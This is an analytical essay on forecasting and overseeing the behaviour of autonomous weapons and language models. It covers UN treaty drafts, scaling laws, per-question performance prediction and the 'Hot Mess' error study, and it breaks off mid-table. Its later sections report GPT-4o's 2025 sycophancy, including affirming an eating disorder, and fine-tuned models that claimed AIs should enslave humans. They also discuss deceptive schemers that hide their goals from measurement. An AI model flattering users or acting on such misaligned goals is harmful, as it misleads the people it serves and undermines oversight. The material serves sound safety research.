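According to the ICRC, a commander needs some understanding of how a weapon works even if years of testing have established its error rate and she controls the surroundings, because she has to know when the test results stop applying. She needs to know how the sensors work at night or in bad weather, and how the weapon reacts to deception. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs. Someone who knows that a bomb steers by satellite signals can foresee that false signals will mislead it, and someone who knows that it follows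 a laser can foresee that smoke may cause problems.

This is a good argument for understanding the parts of a system that an enemy can exploit, but not for being able to explain every output. The ICRC's wording doesn't make this distinction clear. Its summary refers to weapons that people can't understand, predict *or* explain, while its detailed recommendation refers to effects that people can't understand, predict *and* explain. Negotiators would have to choose between the two. With "or", a treaty would prohibit a weapon if nobody could explain how it recognised its targets, even if it had performed exactly as forecast for twenty years. With "and", a weapon might escape the ban as long as someone could explain its mistakes afterwards.

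The formula also doesn't specify how fine-grained the prediction must be, beyond the word "sufficiently". The ICRC can't be asking for fine-grained prediction, because by its own definition the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know the particular target, time or place, and it would still permit many such weapons. A coarse forecast seems to be enough, such as that the weapon will strike only enemy missiles over a particular stretch of sea tonight.

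But the ICRC doesn't accept every coarse forecast. Weapons in a swarm coordinate and may behave in ways that none of them would alone. People could predict this behaviour only as a set of probabilities based on expected conditions, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could direct or limit a swarm on that basis. It concludes that machine-learning weapons of this sort would probably be unlawful by nature.

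A swarm may not deserve a ban just because its behavior can be predicted only as probabilities. An artillery crew also knows only the probable spread of its shells, and the law doesn't prohibit artillery for that. The better objection to swarms is that their probabilities may not hold. Shells scatter for many small and mostly unrelated reasons, so the spread is much the same from one day to the next. In a swarm, one false signal could mislead every member at once. A swarm would be much easier to justify if its members erred independently and its testers had measured how often.

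### The wording in the United Nations drafts

Governments have discussed these questions for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) tried to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. The group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

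The campaign group Article 36 (2025) complained in February 2025 that the then-current draft lacked a clear requirement for users to understand a system and its potential effects. At one stage the draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use, but that line was gone by December 2025.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for its return, arguing that these characteristics are essential to making human control meaningful. The consultation was an online meeting on 28 January. The chair presented his changes there to campaigners, international organisations and states outside the treaty, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026).

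The draft still required prediction. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. It also said states should ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting targets, duration, area and the number of strikes. For weapons that learn during a mission, states should ensure that the weapon couldn't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

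Anticipating an effect means predicting it, so in that respect the deletion changed less than the protests suggest. The loss of "reliable" and "explainable" was more serious because they had no close replacement, though another provision said that people should understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing and training. "Traceable" had no close replacement either. It concerns whether investigators can reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did, which doesn't help anyone predict a strike but is necessary for learning from a bad one.

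The December prohibition was also narrower than the ICRC's because it applied only to use in particular circumstances. A weapon with unpredictable effects in a city might still be lawful in mid-ocean, where there is nobody to hurt. That limit seems reasonable in itself. Under a separate provision, states were to refrain from making weapons that can't comply with the laws of war at all, but the provision didn't list unpredictability as a reason a weapon might be unable to comply.

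The chair issued another version on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July, according to the list of documents kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The July draft contained the missing words again. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, welcomed a provision on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability alongside the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC said that together they put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Its list of what was still missing included a ban on targeting people but not its own proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Presumably it thought the two provisions already covered most of what that ban would cover.

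The chair then made the provision stricter. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that he had removed "adequate" because it was ambiguous, and had required predictable effects as well as predictable operation. The requirement for predictable effects follows Holland Michel's distinction, since a weapon can operate just as its makers intended and still have effects that nobody foresaw. Removing "adequate" also makes sense in principle, but the word had allowed for some unpredictability. Nothing that moves around a battlefield is completely predictable, so a government could fairly ask what the provision now required of it. In another United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate said it had been a challenge to use terms that have separate technical meanings.

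On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaigner Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the provision, but the final report, which the group adopted by consensus at the end of that week, did not include it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the last round of changes removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design, development and ethics. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

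Part of the idea remains. At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and "anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances. The report also contains prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and affirms the need for human control and judgement.

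The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit probably survived in some form too. Just before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye listed the paragraph with that number among those expressing existing obligations. If the ban did survive, the report still forbids commanders to launch weapons whose effects they can't foresee, but it no longer requires manufacturers to make those effects foreseeable.

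### The case against new rules, and the November conference

The report, which is not a treaty, recommends that the convention's Review Conference, due in November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states now support negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 full parties. That is a majority, but under consensus a single objecting party can block a decision.

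Russia told the preparatory meeting that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It also said that such weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. Türkiye didn't want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument. It insisted that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard, including any duty to control a weapon directly and constantly at every phase of its use.

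Other states want more discussion first. India asked for time to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. The United States, which has argued that existing law is enough, said the group needs several more years to work out how that law applies. Austria had already said that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing, and South Africa and Switzerland also pressed for negotiations.

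Opponents of a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons have a better argument than they are often given credit for, and much of it comes from the ICRC. If the law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit, a new ban seems redundant. The ICRC replies that a treaty would give developers and users clarity. That matters most for developers, who otherwise learn that a design was unacceptable only from a later legal review or from a war. It also matters because states interpret existing law differently, for example on when an attack begins. But if a treaty prohibited "insufficiently predictable" weapons without saying how to measure predictability, states would instead disagree about which weapons are predictable enough.

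The argument that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm is also a prediction, and testing it requires the kind of evidence that the deleted provision called for. To claim that its weapon would hit fewer civilians than a human crew, a state has to forecast the weapon's errors in realistic conditions. If it can do that well, a ban on unpredictable weapons is unlikely to prohibit that weapon.

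### Blame for what nobody foresaw

The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave a reason to doubt that this will always be fair. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and has enough control over it.
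2. Some machines go on learning in use, so that neither their makers nor their operators can predict what they will do.
3. Neither group is then responsible for the results.
4. The machine can't take the blame either.

For some harms, then, nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill. An off switch makes little difference, because an operator can't fairly be blamed for not using it if they had no reason to expect a strike.

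Critics of the argument usually deny its first premise. People can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A zookeeper who lets a tiger loose in a town can't predict whom it will attack, or whether it will attack anyone, and that is why she shouldn't have released it. A commander who launches a weapon near a village, knowing that she can't predict what it will do, is in the same position. The ICRC's ban would make this reasoning law by treating the launch itself as the offence.

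The reply works less well when people had good reason for confidence. Suppose that a manufacturer tested a weapon thoroughly, independent experts approved it and the commander stayed within its limits, but it killed someone because of something it had learned in its last hour of flight, which nobody could have discovered. It would be unfair to call any of these people reckless. One could call the death an accident, as some deaths in war are, and say that the state should pay compensation even though nobody is to blame. Matthias's worry would then be about the number of such accidents, which could grow as armies use more weapons that learn during a mission. That is a reason to restrict this kind of learning in particular.

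In the English law of negligence, and in countries that follow it, a careless person generally has to pay only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, but needn't have foreseen how it would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. He won his case because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children might play with them, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship drifted across Sydney Harbour and burned down a wharf. The wharf's owners lost their claim for the fire damage because the court found that fire wasn't a foreseeable result of spilling that kind of oil on water. The law in effect requires coarse prediction, and how coarse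 depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. If a weapon hits a bus, the harm would be foreseeable in almost any war if described as "civilian deaths", but in almost none if described as "a strike caused by sunlight on a wet roof".

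## Language models: forecasting which tasks they will fail

Whether a language model's error was foreseeable can depend on how broadly we describe the error, much as the foreseeability of a harm can depend on how broadly a judge describes it. A *language model* is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a huge collection of existing text well. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

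Developers can forecast a model's average error before they train it, but they often can't predict whether it will get a particular question right. People who use the model to answer questions keep direct control, because they can ignore an answer or close the program, but they have trouble knowing which answers to ignore.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

During training, developers measure error as *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along a regular curve as models get more parameters and more data, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). Kaplan and colleagues soon named such curves *scaling laws*. For a model with $N$ parameters, the loss $L$ roughly follows

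$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.1, every tenfold increase in parameters would multiply the loss by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79. A developer who had measured a few small models could then estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying to train it.

Loss is a very coarse measure, however. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. Wei and colleagues documented such cases the same year and called them *emergent abilities*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ability as emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Examples include reasoning in several steps and translating after seeing only a few samples. This would make dangerous abilities hard to foresee, because tests on smaller models would not reveal them.

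Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole number right |
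|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who recorded only whether the whole number was correct would see almost no progress and then a sudden leap, but could calculate when the leap would come by also recording how many digits were correct, since that improves steadily.

The leap still matters to users, since an account number with one wrong digit is useless. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, developers could have predicted it. Sudden changes can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

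Finer scoring doesn't remove every jump in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested copies of models saved at different points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored the answers as right or wrong, by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and by the squared error of its probabilities. All three scores improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain threshold. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't.

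This makes some abilities easier to forecast. Once one model has crossed the threshold for an ability, a developer can use the scaling law to estimate when another will. But the law doesn't help with an ability that no model has yet, because nobody knows where its threshold is.

Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning* (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This may explain the abilities well, but it doesn't obviously make them easier to predict.

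*Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the sudden appearance of abilities as contested. Part of the dispute is about the definition of "emergent". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under right-or-wrong scoring but gradually under a finer measure. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, researchers still find it hard to extrapolate performance on particular tasks even with carefully chosen metrics, partly because tasks improve with scale in such different ways.

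### Rating questions and profiling models

Developers can test a model once it exists, but they usually report the result as an average. The language model DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 79.8 per cent on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to show how little an average reveals. The average gives the same forecast for every problem in the set, however easy or hard, and it poorly predicts performance on other sets. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports that one model can score above 90 per cent on one reasoning test and below 15 per cent on another.

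Zhou and colleagues built a three-step method for forecasting how a language model will perform on a single question, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* would call solving the alt problem. *Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

The researchers first rate what each question demands on 18 scales they wrote, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. This last scale separates length from difficulty, since ten easy additions take longer than one but don't require better arithmetic. The researchers also record a nineteenth number for how hard it is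 to guess the answer.

One of their examples is a puzzle in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing collections of tests. The researchers compared a sample of its ratings with a consensus of five people and found an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

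They then profile the model by finding, for each scale, the level at which it succeeds half the time. They call this level its ability. To keep the scales apart, they use only questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. The chance of success at level $\ell$ follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(\ell - a)}}$$

where $a$ is the ability and $k$ determines how steeply success falls as questions get harder. The largest Llama model in the study had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If $k$ were 1.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the model would succeed about 88 per cent of the time at level 3 and 26 per cent at level 5.

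Unlike an average, an ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62 per cent of the science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would pull its average below 40 per cent, but its ability score would still be 4.3. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that weak models often fail even when a question demands very little, because they don't reliably treat it as something to answer.

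The last step is to fit a predictor to each model's past successes and failures, using the 19 ratings as inputs. The predictor is a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree puts each question through a series of tests, such as whether its logic rating is above 3, and the forest combines the trees' forecasts. Training a forest for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor.

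### How accurate the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues used a score called AUROC to measure how well the forecasts separated successes from failures. If one question is picked at random from those the model got right and another from those it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Using the model's average accuracy as the forecast for every question also scores 0.5, because it never ranks one question above another.

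They also checked calibration, which is whether, for example, the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 70 per cent. For comparison, they trained a small language model to make the same forecasts from the wording of the questions. Training took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The table gives averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Questions to forecast | AUROC using ratings | AUROC of trained language model | Average calibration error using ratings |
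|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points |
| From new collections of tests | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the trained language model did, but they were better calibrated, with an average error of 1 percentage point compared with the model's 4. On unfamiliar tasks, the ratings' AUROC also fell less than the model's. The AUROC of a third predictor, which used numerical summaries of each question's words, fell to 0.48 on new collections, slightly worse than guessing.

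Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the study, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. If Microsoft took its figure from that result, the figure doesn't mean 88 per cent of the forecasts were correct.

The forecasts worsened much more for some models than for others when the tasks were new. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new collections. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. It also fell sharply for other models trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few extremely hard questions to show where the best models fail, and that its 63 tasks left many combinations of demands untested. If so, better test questions would help, but developers would have to keep writing harder ones as models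 improved.

These scores give a rough estimate of how much the forecasts would help someone using o1, which failed about 16 per cent of all the questions. Suppose she doesn't use it for the fifth of her questions that it is forecast as most likely to fail. On familiar tasks, she would avoid about 62 per cent of its failures, and it would fail about 7 per cent of the questions she still gave it. On new collections, she would avoid only about 42 per cent, and it would fail about 11 per cent of the rest. These figures assume that the forecast scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. The forecasts would save her many mistakes, but she would still have to check important answers.

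The predictor forecasts only whether a model can do a task. If a model can write both harmless and harmful programs, the predictor doesn't forecast which kind it will tend to write when it has a choice. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the study's co-authors looks forward to extending the method to such tendencies, or "propensities". The current scales also cover only text, and few of the questions resemble the work of an agent.

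### Two systems with the same failure rate

Even with a perfect forecast of how often a system will fail, its overseers also need to know which inputs it will fail on. Suppose two systems each fail 20 per cent of the time. The *consistent* system always fails on the same fifth of its inputs and never on the others. The *erratic* system has a 20 per cent chance of failing on any input, independently on each try.

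One way to oversee them is to keep the system away from inputs on which it fails. Another is to run it five times on each input and accept the answer that at least three tries agree on. With the erratic system, this vote goes wrong only if three or more tries fail, which has a probability of

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

| Oversight | Failures of the consistent system | Failures of the erratic system |
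|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote of five tries | 20% | 6% |
| Withholding the consistent system's bad inputs | 0% | 20% |

Voting doesn't help with the consistent system, because all five tries give the same wrong answer. The erratic system is equally likely to fail on every input, so withholding some of them doesn't make it more reliable. Even the best possible predictor would score 0.5 on AUROC for the erratic system, though it would be perfectly calibrated if it forecast 20 per cent for every input.

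A tester who runs each question once can't tell the two systems apart, because either would fail about 200 of a thousand questions drawn from the usual mix. The tester has to run the same questions again and see whether the same ones fail.

The difference also affects how long the forecast stays accurate. If the work changes so that half of the inputs are the kind the consistent system fails on, it will fail half the time, while the erratic system will still fail 20 per cent of the time, whatever the inputs.

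### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure which of these two systems real language models resemble. They were interested in how very capable systems will fail. A misaligned system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, while a "hot mess" would do things that served no goal.

They ran the same model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results scatter around that average. In the simplest case, a try scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the average score on an input is $m$, then

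$$\underbrace{1 - m}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-m)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{m(1-m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

For the erratic system, $m$ is 0.8 on every input, so the error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. For the consistent system, $m$ is 0 on the bad inputs and 1 on the rest. Its average error is also 0.20, but all of it is bias.

Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the total variance divided by the total error. Incoherence is 0.8 for the erratic system and 0 for the consistent one. They used this kind of scoring for programming tasks, where each result lists the tests that the model's code passed or failed. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related measure based on probabilities.

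They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 tries per question. All of these date from 2025 and are well behind the models of late 2026. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge
- repairing faults in real software
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

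On all of these tasks, incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about disconnection.

Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. But when the researchers instructed the models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning is often a sign that a model is having difficulty, rather than the cause of its inconsistent answers.

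On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose. The researchers call this last trend noisy.

In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right direction before they learned to follow it reliably. The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI systems by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings reflect people's impressions.

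Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they expect bias to dominate as models improve in systems whose developers rewarded the wrong thing.

### Criticism of the hot mess result

The paper drew several critical posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's definition of incoherence is a poor guide to danger. By that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent, but he sees no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently pursue goals against his interests. He adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. He also complains that the paper comes close to assuming that there will be no deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide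 their real goals until they can act on them.

Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied. He apologised for the blog post about it, which the team had written hastily and later revised, but defended the paper itself. He thought a model with tiny bias would be safer, because any unwanted goal it pursued would vary between copies and from moment to moment. He said a deceptive schemer fits the definition of bias well, since it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want.

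This is correct by definition, but the measurement could easily miss such a schemer. Suppose the erratic system also does the same harmful thing every time it meets a particular kind of input, which accounts for one in ten thousand inputs. Its incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.7996. The average would look the same with or without this dangerous, perfectly consistent habit, and if the test questions didn't include that kind of input, the habit wouldn't appear in the results at all.

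Incoherence on this measure can also rise when a system improves. In the right-or-wrong calculation, the incoherence on a single input equals $m$, the success rate. If developers cut the erratic system's failures from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, its incoherence would rise from 0.8 to 0.99. This may explain part of the rise for larger models on hard questions, since those models also answered more of those questions correctly. It doesn't explain the rise with longer reasoning, because accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer.

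RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about what the experiments found. RobertM thinks most of them show that coherence stayed the same or increased with size. Sohl-Dickstein says more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of three settings, but those two were the survey and the artificial exercise. The third, the only one that used ordinary language models, gave mixed results, so RobertM's doubts about size seem reasonable. Sohl-Dickstein calls the link between incoherence and size complex, but he calls the link with task length "extremely robust", and the data seem to support him on length.

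In another reply in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the research team agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. They also accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A model can be consistent in this narrow sense and still contradict itself within a single answer.

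*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments do not suffice to establish the paper's conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, even an accurate measurement of incoherence wouldn't show an engineer what to repair.

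### When voting helps

Hägele and colleagues tested a form of voting on o4-mini by collecting 320 answers to each science question and averaging the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging ten answers cut it to a tenth. Bias stayed the same, as it would for a consistent system.

Voting can also raise the failure rate. Suppose a third system never fails on two thirds of its inputs but fails at random 60 per cent of the time on the rest, so its overall failure rate is also 20 per cent. A majority of five tries would be wrong on about 68 per cent of the hard inputs, raising the overall rate to about 23 per cent. The system's overseers would do better to withhold the hard inputs, if they could recognise them, or to use voting only on inputs where the system is usually right.

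The three systems have the same failure rate but need different kinds of oversight. To choose the right kind, an overseer needs a coarse prediction of how the failures are spread over the inputs and whether they repeat.

Voting also requires a system to make several attempts before any of them takes effect. That is easy with a multiple-choice question, but Hägele and colleagues point out that it is impractical for a system acting in the world, because people usually can't undo its actions between attempts. An agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer. It could draft five and send the most common version, but it would have to choose before anyone knew how the customer would reply.

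## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: unforeseen behaviour that could be withdrawn

A company that runs a language model on its own computers can withdraw it, even when nobody can undo what the model has already done. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI hadn't foreseen the change, but it kept direct control throughout and restored the earlier version about five days after it began releasing the new one.

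### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Engineers first train it on examples of good responses. Then they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

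The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, the chatbot's memory of users, and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

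A calculation with invented figures shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the scores are

$$\text{frank} = 1 - 0.5w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

Suppose three changes each raise $w$ by 0.2, starting from zero. An engineer who tests any one change alone finds that the frank answer scores 0.90 and the flattering answer scores 0.66. With all three changes, $w$ is 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.70.

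### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on stored sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which flattery should raise and which training had just rewarded the model for earning.

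OpenAI also had experienced staff try the model by hand. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics than to these vague concerns, which it later called "the wrong call".

The testers' unease was a very coarse prediction, and it turned out to be right. This one case doesn't prove that OpenAI should always act on such feelings. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers had felt the same way about updates that caused no trouble, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that information.

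OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but hadn't measured it in this model. A test would probably have caught the problem, so the model's behaviour was unforeseen but foreseeable, like that of the autothrottle on flight 214.

### From release to withdrawal

All the dates except the last come from OpenAI. The last is from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

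| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is wrong and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Chief executive Sam Altman says free users have the earlier version back and paying users will get it later that day |

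The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI could change it quickly as a partial remedy before applying the slower, full one.

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number as 500 million a week. OpenAI could easily withdraw the update because it ran the model itself and still had the previous version. If it had published the model for anyone to download, people could have kept using their copies. If the fault had appeared only in rare conversations, OpenAI might have taken months to notice it, while the harm built up.

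The number of users also increased the possible harm. If one in ten thousand weekly users had acted on a harmful answer, that would have been 50,000 people in a week.

### What withdrawal could not undo

OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

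The user in that case was only pretending. It is unclear how many people the update harmed, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives an estimate. A New York Times article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update. The article described people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", but such cases may have had other causes, including other versions of the model.

Restoring the old model stopped the bad advice but didn't undo its effects on people who had already followed it. If someone had left a job or broken with a relative because ChatGPT praised the idea, they might not even have heard that the update had been withdrawn. OpenAI's accounts describe changes to the model and to its tests, but no attempt to find or warn people who had received harmful answers.

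Still, withdrawing the update quickly probably prevented most of the harm it could have done. This somewhat supports the view that prediction is only a means to control. OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to offer some new models to volunteers first. It also conceded that it "can't predict every issue", so it expected to keep finding some problems through use.

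### Emergent misalignment

In hindsight, it isn't surprising that rewarding a model for approval made it flatter people. Two months before the update, researchers had published a result that was much harder to explain. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and later experiments.

The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security hole, without mentioning it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on new tasks, more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans,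 harmful or illegal advice, and praise for Nazi ideology. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and they excluded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

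The team had chosen those eight questions partly because they brought out the effect. In an interview with Filan (2025), Owain Evans, who supervised the research, discussed a lower figure of 6 per cent for a set of questions the team had fixed in advance. The model was also inconsistent. When asked who it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

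The researchers trained other copies on different data to find out what caused the effect:

| Training examples | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user hadn't asked for | 20% of answers to the eight questions |
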